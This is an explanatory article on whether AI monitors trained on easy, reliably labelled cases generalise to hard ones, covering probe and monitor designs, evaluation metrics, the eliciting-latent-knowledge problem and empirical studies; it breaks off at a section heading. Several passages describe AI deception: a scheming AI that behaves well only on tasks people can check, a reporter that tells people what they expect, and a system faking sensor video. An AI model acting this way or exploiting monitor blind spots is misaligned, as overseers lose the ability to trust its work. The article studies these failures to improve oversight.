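# Easy-to-hard generalisation of AI monitors

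## What does it mean to train a monitor on easy cases and use it on hard ones?

A monitor is any system that scores another AI's output, reasoning or internal state for a property such as correctness, honesty or harm. Developers often train monitors on examples labelled by people, who label easy examples far more reliably than hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalisation is a model's performance on hard cases after training only on easy cases with reliable labels. This matters for monitors because people most want to use them on cases they cannot judge themselves.

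Suppose a software company uses an AI model to write code and wants a monitor to catch dangerous faults in it. The company's engineers collect a few thousand short code changes, most of them under fifty lines. They read and run each one and label it sound or faulty, and nearly all of the labels are right. They train the monitor on these changes, and it does well on new short ones. Then the AI model submits a change of 30,000 lines across four hundred files. Nobody can check it in any reasonable time, so the engineers run the monitor, which gives it a score of 0.04, meaning it is almost certainly sound. But the monitor was not trained on any change close to this size, and the engineers can't tell whether the score is right.

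The company in this example is invented, but real reviewers face similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that AI-assisted coding had added to the burden on reviewers. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report that it was easier to keep up. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that reviewers detect fewer defects in large changes, which adds to the problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described an AI code reviewer that OpenAI had trained for the task, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. To measure how many faults it finds, the team had to use faults that people had already found. Even among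 these, the reviewer found a larger share in human-written code than in code written by OpenAI's own model.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case, in which a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* uses a graph to describe the general problem. As AI improves, the tasks it can do get harder, but the tasks that people can reliably evaluate do not.

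### Kinds of monitor

An activation probe takes in numbers rather than text. As a language model processes a transcript, it computes a long vector of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The probe is a small classifier on top of these vectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version, a weighted sum averaged over the transcript:

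f = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the activation vector for token j, n is the number of tokens, and w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. A standard function converts f plus a learned constant into a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the transcript if the score passes a chosen threshold. Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has already computed the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that they use about six orders of magnitude less compute than monitors made from medium-sized language models.

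A prompted monitor is a language model that is given the transcript and a written question about it. Its output depends on how the developers ask. Kramár and colleagues took a yes-or-no decision from the model's reply. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, asked for a single 1 or 0 and used the probability the model assigned to 1 as the score. In another mode, they let the model reason first and then state a number from 0 to 100. The easy-to-hard problem still partly applies to a prompted monitor, even though nobody has trained it for the task. Somebody has to choose the wording of the prompt and the threshold, and the natural way to choose them is to see what works on cases with known answers.

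A fine-tuned monitor takes in the same kind of text, but its developers have trained the language model's weights on labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final layer, which normally chooses the next word, with a classifier that outputs a score, and trained the whole model. Martin and Roger kept the written question and trained the model to give the right one-token answer. Far more of a fine-tuned monitor depends on the training set, including any peculiarities of the easy cases in it.

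Reward models, also known as verifiers, take a prompt and a candidate answer and output a single score, which is higher for better answers. Burns and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons in which a person chose between two replies to the same dialogue. The model learns scores whose difference predicts the choice, so a score means little unless it is compared with another. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Developers use reward models mostly to train other models, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that a model for this purpose needs a different design from one that reviews code for human readers. A checker used in training can be over-sensitive, but a deployed reviewer that keeps raising false alarms will lose its users.

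Finally, a monitor may read reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many language models write out before they answer. This is usually a prompted or fine-tuned monitor with a different input. One of Martin and Roger's test sets contains traces in which a model answers a biology question. In some of them, the model covertly works through a maths problem at the same time, which the monitor has to detect.

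### Four senses of "harder"

The word "hard" covers several different things in this literature, and a monitor may cope with one of them and fail at another.

A hard case is usually one where the task needs more skill. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, define hardness by people's ability to label a case correctly, and note that even people with doctorates, or working towards them, get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. Researchers disagree about how to measure this kind of difficulty, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes an ongoing debate over whether easy training data is enough. A more demanding task can also make the evidence available to a monitor less useful. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), reasoning traces on a hard set of science questions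 were less monitorable than traces on an easier set. One suggested reason is that a model may rely on a hint when a question is too hard for it, without clearly writing out the steps.

Hard cases may also involve subtler misbehaviour. A code change that weakens a login check under one rare condition takes about as much programming knowledge to understand as one that deletes the check, but it is much easier to miss. Training sets tend to leave out such cases because labels for ambiguous examples are unreliable. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, those that could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o rate each example's stakes from 1 to 10, then discarded everything it rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but they filtered their test data in the same way, so we can learn little from their results about borderline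 conversations.

Length can also make a transcript hard to monitor, even when the offence in it is blatant. With an averaging probe, enough harmless text can outweigh the harmful tokens. Suppose that ten harmful tokens contribute +4 each, every harmless token contributes −1, and an average above zero indicates harm. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is (40 − 10)/20 = 1.5. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens with the same ten harmful ones, it is (40 − 9,990)/10,000, or about −1. Language-model monitors have no such simple formula and behave less predictably. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened simulated agent sessions from 2 turns to 64. Of seven monitors, two that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and the drop was not predictable from their short-session results.

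The last possibility is that the monitored model is more capable than the monitor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal strength, rated on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. The estimated chance of successful oversight at that gap was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. These are games and not trained monitors, so the exact figures will not transfer, but the spread suggests that the outcome depends on more than the size of the gap. Building the monitor from the same underlying model as the system it watches, as OpenAI did with its code reviewer, closes the gap in capability but does not address length or subtlety.

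The software company may face all of these at once. The 30,000-line change is long and takes more skill to follow, any fault in it may be well hidden, and the model that wrote it may be newer than the monitor. Most experiments vary only one of these, so they cover only part of what the company needs to know.

### A new topic is not a harder case

All four differ from a change of topic or style. Researchers call test data in-distribution when it comes from the same kind of source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when it does not. Harder cases are usually out-of-distribution, but many out-of-distribution cases are no harder. For example, training a monitor on Python and testing it on Java changes the topic but not necessarily the difficulty.

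Martin and Roger trained a monitor to recognise conversations in which a user seeks help with cyber attacks, then tested it on transcripts of AI agents, where it had to spot dangerous actions that nobody had requested. The monitor gained 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts would have given. This is good evidence that monitors can generalise from one subject to a related one, but weak evidence about generalising from easy cases to hard ones, because the design did not ensure that the agent transcripts were harder for people to label than the conversations.

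If a monitor does badly on a new topic, its developers can label some examples and train it further. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting significantly improved their probes. Developers can't do this when the monitor fails because the cases are too hard for people to judge.

Ansh, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, points out that the subjects people can evaluate aren't necessarily the easier ones. Designing secure cryptography may be just as difficult as AI safety research, and people may evaluate it better only because they have put more work into it. If so, a developer could train a monitor on difficult work that people can check, and then rely on transfer between subjects instead of transfer from easy work to hard work. Ansh guesses that transfer between subjects would be easier to achieve, but says it is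 far from guaranteed. The software company, for example, might train on old, very large changes whose faults have since been found.

### Clean labels on easy cases, flawed labels on hard ones

Suppose instead that the engineers include the large changes in the training set, but only skim each one and guess its label. They have moved from easy-to-hard generalisation to weak-to-strong generalisation, which is how well a stronger model performs when trained on a weaker supervisor's error-prone labels.

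Burns and colleagues set up the standard experiment with a small language model in place of the fallible human. They fine-tune the small model on true labels and then have it label new examples, which it sometimes gets wrong. They fine-tune a much larger model on those labels, and separately on true labels to give a ceiling for comparison. They hope the larger model already has the ability to do the task, so that even poor labels are enough to bring it out.

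The two arrangements go wrong in different ways. With clean labels on easy cases, every label is correct, but many rules may fit those cases equally well and give different answers on hard ones. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct way of judging them stays the same. With flawed labels on hard cases, the training data covers the hard cases, but some of the labels are wrong. If the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern, the stronger model can learn that pattern. The two problems are related because one natural pattern is to label easy examples well and hard ones badly, which is why Burns and colleagues ran easy-to-hard experiments alongside their main ones. They thought it unclear which arrangement would prove more relevant.

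*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) contrasts training on an easier task, in the hope that the skill carries over, with breaking a hard task into parts that people can supervise. The second approach is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that strengthen the supervisor, often with help from AI. Ansh proposes combining easy-to-hard training with scalable oversight. In one of his proposals, a person compares two answers with the help of a model's critiques and records how confident they are, and the developers train a reward model only on the confident comparisons. The reward model still learns from easy cases, but the critiques make more cases easy for the person to judge.

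### Measuring a monitor

AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose three bad transcripts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one bad and one good transcript (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

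AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which is a problem for anyone who has to act on the scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor above catches two of the three bad transcripts. Suppose every score is halved on longer transcripts. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but the monitor catches none of the bad transcripts at the same threshold.

For a working monitor, two rates matter more: the true positive rate, which is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of good cases it flags. Because bad cases are usually rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 bad transcripts and raises 999 false alarms (1% of the 99,900 good ones), so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

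If the cases get harder and the true positive rate falls to 50% while the false positive rate stays the same, the monitor misses 50 bad transcripts instead of 10 and still raises 999 false alarms. The staff who review the flags see 1,049 of them instead of 1,089. The number of false alarms would vary by about thirty between batches by chance alone, so the staff could easily fail to notice that the monitor was now missing half of the bad transcripts.

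The same system can look quite different on the two kinds of measure. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe found 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor found 55%. Martin and Roger therefore also report an AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, where a deployed monitor would have to operate.

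Neither measure separates the effect of easy training data from the ability that the model had to begin with. Hase and colleagues introduced the supervision gap recovered (SGR) for that purpose:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the same hard test: after training on easy data ("easy"), after training on hard data ("hard"), and with no training on the task ("unsupervised"). If a model scores 60% untrained, 72% after easy training and 75% after hard training, the SGR is 12/15, or 80%. The easy-trained model still gets 28% of the hard cases wrong. The SGR also becomes unstable when hard training barely improves the score. If the three scores were 60%, 61% and 62%, a one-point change in the "easy" score would move the SGR by 50 percentage points.

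Burns and colleagues use a similar ratio for weak-to-strong experiments, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student closes. The student is the strong model trained on the supervisor's weak labels, and the ceiling is the score of the strong model trained on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 50%.

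Readers need the strong model's untrained score to interpret a high PGR, because the PGR doesn't show whether training on weak labels improved the model. Suppose the strong model in the last example would have scored 72% with no training. The weak labels then made it two points worse, but the PGR is still 50%. Hase and colleagues chose an untrained baseline because, in their experiments, an untrained strong model could greatly outperform a trained weak one. Burns and colleagues saw a similar result on chess puzzles, where strong models trained on labels from much weaker ones sometimes did worse than untrained strong models.

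An experimenter needs correct labels for the hard test cases to calculate any of these figures. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only on questions that people had labelled reliably, and that their results may not hold where almost no amount of human effort would produce a reliable answer. The 30,000-line change may well be such a case.

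## Why might a monitor's judgement carry over, and why might it not?

The software company's engineers can't check their monitor's score of 0.04 for the 30,000-line change. They could still trust the score if they had good reason to think that what the monitor learned from short changes also holds for long ones.

### The case for carrying over

The language model underlying a monitor has already been trained on a vast amount of text, including code, bug reports and arguments about what went wrong. Representing the difference between sound and faulty code helps a model predict such text, so the model may already represent what a fault is. If it does, the engineers' few thousand labels only have to pick out that concept from the many the model represents, and easy examples may do that as well as hard ones. This would help to explain why McKenzie and colleagues' probes needed so few new labels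 to improve.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued that an AI that predicts events well must already have worked out what is going on, so the most natural way for it to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into human language. They thought this plausible at first sight, though most of their report is about how it could fail. Ansh adds that the real structure of the data may be easier to learn than a labeller's biases. If so, a person might need to label only the cases they feel sure about.

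People also argue that judging work is often easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking a finished one, because the checker only has to confirm that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. Ansh mentions this as a hope behind scalable oversight. If this is also true of code, a monitor could judge code that it could not have written.

The argument that checking work is easier than producing it holds better when the verdict is "faulty" than when it is "sound". A reviewer can show that a code change is faulty by finding one input that makes it fail, but showing that it is sound means ruling out every such input, which may be harder than writing the change was. A score of 0.04 amounts to a claim that no such input exists. The argument also concerns only what a monitor could do. Even if a model can recognise a well-hidden fault, training it on easy cases may produce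 a monitor that relies on something else.

### Two reporters that agree on every easy case

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same as if the diamond were safe. The part of the AI that predicts the video must have taken the swap or tampering into account to get the video right.

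The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It uses the predictor's internal computation, much as an activation probe does. They can't train it on the complicated cases, because people would often label those wrongly. Instead, they train it on cases where a weak AI runs the building, because people can follow every action that AI takes and any tampering is obvious.

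This training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's own representation into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and picks the matching description. The "human simulator" uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

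While the weak AI is in charge, people reach the right conclusions, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have identical training loss. More easy data of the same kind will not distinguish them. When a capable AI fakes the video, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Any mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even with every mistake removed, training gives the AI no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they already think is true. Asking the AI whether it is honest doesn't help, because people would expect an honest AI to say yes, and an AI that predicts their beliefs will also say yes.

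The software company has the same problem. Its monitor may have learned to detect faults, or to predict whether an engineer who read the change would call it faulty. The engineers are nearly always right about short changes, so the monitor would be about equally accurate on these either way.

Christiano and colleagues do not estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. They look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, and if they find one, they look for a better method. A method therefore fails their test if nobody can say which reporter it would produce. Their argument is strong evidence that easy labels don't determine which reporter training produces, but weak evidence about what most monitors have learned.

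A general property of the reporters' answers may not be enough to tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on proposed solutions, discusses rewarding a reporter when its answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could meet this requirement without becoming honest. Where a person would be unsure what had happened, it could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities the person would consider. Its answers would then vary without being better informed.

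### A worked example

We can reduce the problem to two features. Let t be +1 if an output is correct and −1 otherwise, and let h be +1 if the output looks right to a person and −1 otherwise. On all the easy data, t = h.

Suppose that the model represents h twice as strongly as t, making h more salient, and that a probe receives the pair (t, 2h). The easy data contains only correct outputs at (1, 2) and incorrect ones at (−1, −2). Many straight lines separate them, and a maximum-margin probe uses the one farthest from the nearest case. A line based on t alone would be at a distance of 1, and one based on h alone would be at a distance of 2. The best line weights the two inputs in the proportion 1 to 2 and is at a distance of √5, or about 2.24. The probe's score is therefore t + 2 × 2h = t + 4h.

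If the model instead represents t twice as strongly, the probe receives (2t, h), and by the same reasoning the score is 4t + h. We call these probes A and B.

| Case | t | h | Probe A: t + 4h | Probe B: 4t + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, looks right | +1 | +1 | +5 | +5 |
| Incorrect, looks wrong | −1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Correct, looks wrong | +1 | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| Incorrect, looks right | −1 | +1 | +3 | −3 |

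Easy data contains only the cases in the top two rows, where both probes are 100% accurate and give identical scores. Now suppose that t = h in only 70% of hard cases. Probe A follows h, so its accuracy falls to 70%, while probe B stays at 100%. When t and h disagree, scores shrink from 5 to 3, which might alert a careful developer that something has changed. But the developer couldn't tell from this which probe they have, because the scores shrink equally for both.

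Developers can correct probe A by adding one labelled case and its mirror image. The first is a correct output that looks wrong, which the probe receives as (1, −2). The second is an incorrect output that looks right, which it receives as (−1, 2). A probe that follows h gets both cases wrong. The dividing line farthest from all four kinds of case ignores h, so the score becomes t, and accuracy on the hard cases rises from 70% to 100%.

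Maximum-margin probes respond to one unusual case because only the cases nearest the line determine where it goes. Other probes need more such cases. For example, one simple design uses the average correct case minus the average incorrect case as its weights. If t and h disagree in a share s of the training cases (equally often for correct and incorrect outputs), the weights on t and h are in the proportion 1 to 2 − 4s. The score for a correct output that looks wrong is then proportional to 1 − 2(2 − 4s), or 8s − 3. This is positive only if s is above 3/8, so t and h would have to disagree in more than 37.5% of the training cases.

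The probe's behaviour on hard cases therefore depends on how salient each feature is and on how many cases the developers can label where the features disagree. Accuracy on easy data was 100% throughout. The software company may already have some useful cases, such as old changes that reviewers approved but that later failed.

### Features that never vary in the training data

In the example above, the misleading feature was closely related to truth. In the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks argued that a feature unrelated to truth could also mislead a probe, even if that feature never changed in the training data.

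The XOR ("exclusive or") of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose a model has a feature a that is +1 when a code change is sound and −1 when it is faulty, and also represents the XOR of "sound" and "long". The XOR feature equals a on short changes and −a on long ones, so training data with only short changes can't distinguish the two. If both features are equally salient, a probe trained on that data gives them equal weight. Its score is then a + a = 2a on short changes but a − a = 0 on long ones, where it does no better than chance.

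Marks expected models not to represent such arbitrary combinations, and ran experiments to show this. He gave the language model LLaMA-2-13B statements about which country a city is in, each starting with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and half containing the word "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), though the model had no obvious use for that information. A probe that detected only whether at least one of the two was present would score 75%, because it would be right for three of the four combinations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe no longer beat 75%, so its success seems to depend on something the model had learned.

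Others had mixed results. One commenter, who had low confidence in the result, tried a different model on product reviews and found that probes were over 90% accurate on the separate features but at most 75% accurate on their XOR. Another reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, passed 75% accuracy on XOR only in the last layer and at one point in training.

Another problem with the argument in its simplest form is that it implies probes should almost never work on new data, since some feature nearly always differs between the training and test data. In practice, probes often do work on new data. Marks's own probe for true statements worked on "Bob" statements after training on "Alice" ones, although transfer from statements without "not" to those with it was worse. The most likely explanation is that models represent basic features more strongly than combinations of them.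 Suppose the model represents a twice as strongly as the XOR. The score in the worked example is then 4a + a = 5a on short changes and 4a − a = 3a on long ones, so the probe is less confident on long changes but still right every time. One reply to Marks made this point and argued that we should expect basic features to be more salient because they are more useful to the model.

According to the same reply, this is an ordinary misleading correlation between a feature and its XOR with another, not a new kind of problem. It is harder for a monitor's developer to find, though. A developer can search the training set for features that correlate with the labels, but that search will miss features that never vary. Easy training sets tend to have several of these, since their cases may all be short, checkable by one person and from older models. Marks also doubted that more varied data could deal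 with every possible combination of features.

### When a student can outdo its labels

Theorists have also asked when a student trained on a weaker teacher's flawed labels will become more accurate than the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's expected gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. A student that copied every label would also copy every mistake, so it can only do better if something leads it to depart from the labels where they are wrong.

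One reason a monitor's judgement might carry over is that the teacher's errors are scattered and cancel out. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates a teacher's error into variance, which comes from chance in its training, and bias, which is systematic. If variance is by far the larger part, a student can always achieve an error that falls faster with more data than the teacher's does. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found idealised conditions in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Leaving constants aside, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01. They also found conditions in which the student does not improve at all.

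Adding more of the teacher's labels does not always help. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for linear regression, the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels the student has too little to learn from, and with too many it picks up the teacher's noise.

These results give limited reassurance about monitors, because people's errors on hard cases are often systematic. If a faulty change looks sound, most reviewers will miss the fault, and collecting more of their labels will not correct the error.

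A student can also improve by learning something that its teacher could not use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) divides data into cases with an easy pattern, cases with a hard pattern and "overlap" cases with both. The teacher can use only the easy pattern, but this is enough to label the overlap cases well. The student learns the hard pattern from those cases and can then apply it where the easy one is missing. For example, a code change might delete a login check and pass unchecked user input to a database. The engineers notice the deleted check and label the change faulty, and from that label the monitor may learn that unchecked input is a fault too.

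The number of overlap cases matters more than the total number of cases, because the teacher's labels are too unreliable on cases that have only the hard pattern. To prove that the student improves, Shin and colleagues also assume that the hard cases the teacher mislabelled resemble enough of the overlap cases it labelled correctly, and that the student usually gives similar cases the same answer. The student can then extend correct answers from the overlap cases to the hard ones.

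*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a similar result for a specific pair of small neural networks, following the student through its training. The proof requires overlap cases to be much more common than cases with only the hard pattern, although the student also improved in a simulation where the two were equally common. In that simulation, 30% of cases had only the hard pattern, and the teacher's accuracy of 85.1% is about what it would score by guessing on those cases and getting the rest right.

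When trained on 75 of the teacher's labels, the student memorised them and did no better than the teacher. With 2,000, it ended up more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, it was almost perfect early in training but got worse as it fit the teacher's mistakes. Oh and colleagues also tried altered images of handwritten digits, where the gains were much smaller. The student was 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. These differences are about as large as the variation in accuracy between runs, so the digit results add little evidence.

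For monitors, the most doubtful assumption in both papers is that the easy pattern is absent from hard cases. In the worked example, probe A's score is t + 4h. If h were 0 on hard cases, the score would be t, and the probe would always be right despite giving h far too much weight. It fails only because h is present and points the wrong way. A very long code change may give a reviewer no impression of whether it is sound, which is close to what the theory assumes. But if the AI that wrote the change was trained to produce work that people approve of, its faulty changes may look right.

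Another common assumption is that the teacher's training data and the student's have the same make-up. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data in which most cases share a misleading association, such as between a type of bird and its usual background, and a minority do not. If the minority's share is the same in both training sets, the student improves on the teacher, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. In one of their theoretical examples, with shares of 40% and 10%, the student did worse than its teacher when the majority and minority were different enough.

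In their experiments on four image datasets, the gain also shrank as the shares moved apart, even when the student's data became more balanced than the teacher's. For a monitor, the minority would be outputs that look right but are wrong, or look wrong but are right. These are rare among the easy cases that people label and probably more common among hard ones, so the two shares are likely to differ.

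None of these proofs covers a monitored AI that behaves differently when people can check its work. Ansh points out that a scheming AI, meaning one that secretly works against its developers, could probably recognise the kinds of task that people can evaluate. It could behave well on those and cause problems elsewhere. The easy cases would then contain no examples of the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch.

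## Do models trained on easy questions answer hard ones?

We can't determine from theory alone whether training on easy questions is enough, because that depends on what the underlying model represents and how strongly. Several experiments have tested easy training on models that answer exam questions or solve puzzles, which is a different task from judging another AI's work. The results still matter for monitors, because developers build monitors from the same language models and also hope that a few easy labels will bring out knowledge the model already has.

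The two jobs can also be very similar. In several of the experiments below, the model answers a multiple-choice question by scoring how likely each option is to be correct and picking the highest. But a monitor's scores also have to work with a fixed threshold, and a model can rank the options correctly on every question even if its scores are much lower on hard ones. Exam writers also write the wrong options, whereas an AI trained to win approval may produce wrong answers that are much more convincing.

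### Easy questions as training data

Hase and colleagues reported early evidence that training large language models on easy questions can work well. They started with seven measures of question difficulty. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly four smaller language models did on the question.

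The measures often disagreed about which questions were hard. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the model-based measure had a correlation of at most 0.14 with the human ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Accuracy still fell as questions got harder on any of the measures, so each one at least partly reflected how hard the questions were.

The team applied three methods to several open models, mainly versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In-context learning puts up to ten questions and their answers in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, which is like showing a prompted monitor some labelled cases. QLoRA, a memory-efficient form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights, which is like fine-tuning a monitor. The third method was a linear probe. QLoRA and the probes used 160 training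 questions.

The table shows in-context learning results for the largest Llama-2 model. The supervision gap recovered (SGR) is the share of the improvement from hard training that easy training also achieves.

| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions | Number of hard test questions | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 1,588 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
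| MMLU (science and maths) | High school | College | 603 | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 427 | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 333 | 79% | 19% to 139% |

Every estimate is between 70% and 100%, but only the ARC estimate is precise. The interval for StrategyQA includes zero, so training on easy questions may not have helped there.

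Some of the improvement may also have little to do with difficulty. On GSM8k questions of all levels, the untrained model got 4.8% right, and 56.2% with eight worked examples in the prompt. Eight examples are too few to teach arithmetic, so they more likely showed the model how to set out its reasoning and state an answer, which easy examples can do as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues don't think their models merely learned the format, because training on ARC also helped with college questions from a different dataset, MMLU. But both datasets are multiple-choice and the team used the same prompt layout for both, so this result doesn't rule out that explanation.

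Training on easy questions became less effective as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. With in-context learning, the SGR on college questions was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. There was some decline with the other training methods too. The software company's monitor may have the same problem, since it has to generalise from fifty lines to 30,000, although nobody knows how to compare that gap with the one between third grade and college.

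*The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024), a summary for general readers, suggests that training on easy data will continue to work about as well as training on hard data as models become more capable, at least in settings like these. On MMLU, the SGR was 109% for the smallest Llama-2 model, 75% for the middle one and 97% for the largest. These figures show no sign of a decline, but three sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend.

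### Linear probes

Of the three methods, the probes are the most similar to a monitor. For each answer option, Hase and colleagues gave the model the question together with that option and computed a weighted sum of the activations at the last token. An averaging probe used for monitoring does the same calculation over all the tokens instead of only the last.

Probes raised accuracy less than in-context learning did. With training questions of mixed difficulty, probes raised accuracy on MMLU from 48.3% to 53.0%, while in-context learning raised it to 56.8%. On ARC, probes raised it from 85.9% to 89.5%, and in-context learning raised it to 91.8%. Hase and colleagues say their main finding holds across training methods, but in their breakdown by method they describe the supervision gap recovered (SGR) as high across datasets only for in-context learning and QLoRA. They couldn't use probes on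 GSM8k because it has no answer options to score.

The team also used probes to study which questions are worth labelling, a decision that a monitor's developers have to make. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 40 easy labels cost the same as 20 hard ones. For the same money, training on easy questions more often than not gave better accuracy on hard questions. The two exceptions were StrategyQA and ARC sorted by the kind of thinking required, where training on hard questions caught up or overtook as the budget grew.

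They then added wrong labels to the MMLU training questions, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Training on easy questions became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. This is encouraging for the software company, because its engineers label short changes almost perfectly but might well get more than a fifth of the very large ones wrong if they skimmed them.

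### Chess puzzles and language tasks

Burns and colleagues mainly trained models on a weak supervisor's labels, but they also trained some on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The puzzles came from a website that gives both players and puzzles Elo ratings, treating each attempt as a game between the two. The team fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300, and counted puzzles rated above 2,000 as hard. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,300 should solve a puzzle rated 2,000 about once in 57 attempts.

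After training on easy puzzles, the models did better on the test puzzles overall, but about the same or slightly worse on the hard ones. So if training on hard puzzles helped at all, the SGR on hard puzzles was around zero or negative, which the overall average doesn't show. The benefit did extend partway up the difficulty range, often to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher.

Chess may be an unusually tough test because the models had already learned from the games of players rated 1,800 or above before this training, which left less for it to add. The difficulty ratings are also imperfect, since they cover a whole sequence of moves and the models only had to find the first one. Finding a good move is also less like a monitor's job than scoring a given answer is.

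The team's language tasks are closer to monitoring, because the model had to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a given answer to a science question was correct. Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could consistently get it right. They then varied the difficulty of the training questions while keeping the number of questions the same. Even though all the labels were correct, accuracy was generally lower when the training set was limited to easier questions. Large models trained on easy questions still often did well, but the test sets contained both easy and hard questions, so these results don't show how the models did on the hard ones.

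In another experiment, the team had GPT-4 judge which question in each pair was easier. They trained models on the questions it rated easiest and tested them on hard ones, with good results. They call these results preliminary, and warn that noise in the difficulty ratings may have made generalisation look better than it was. For example, if GPT-4 rated some hard questions as easy, the models would have trained on hard questions. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although some of these were easier for small models because they gave more context.

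### Difficulty measured by thousands of models

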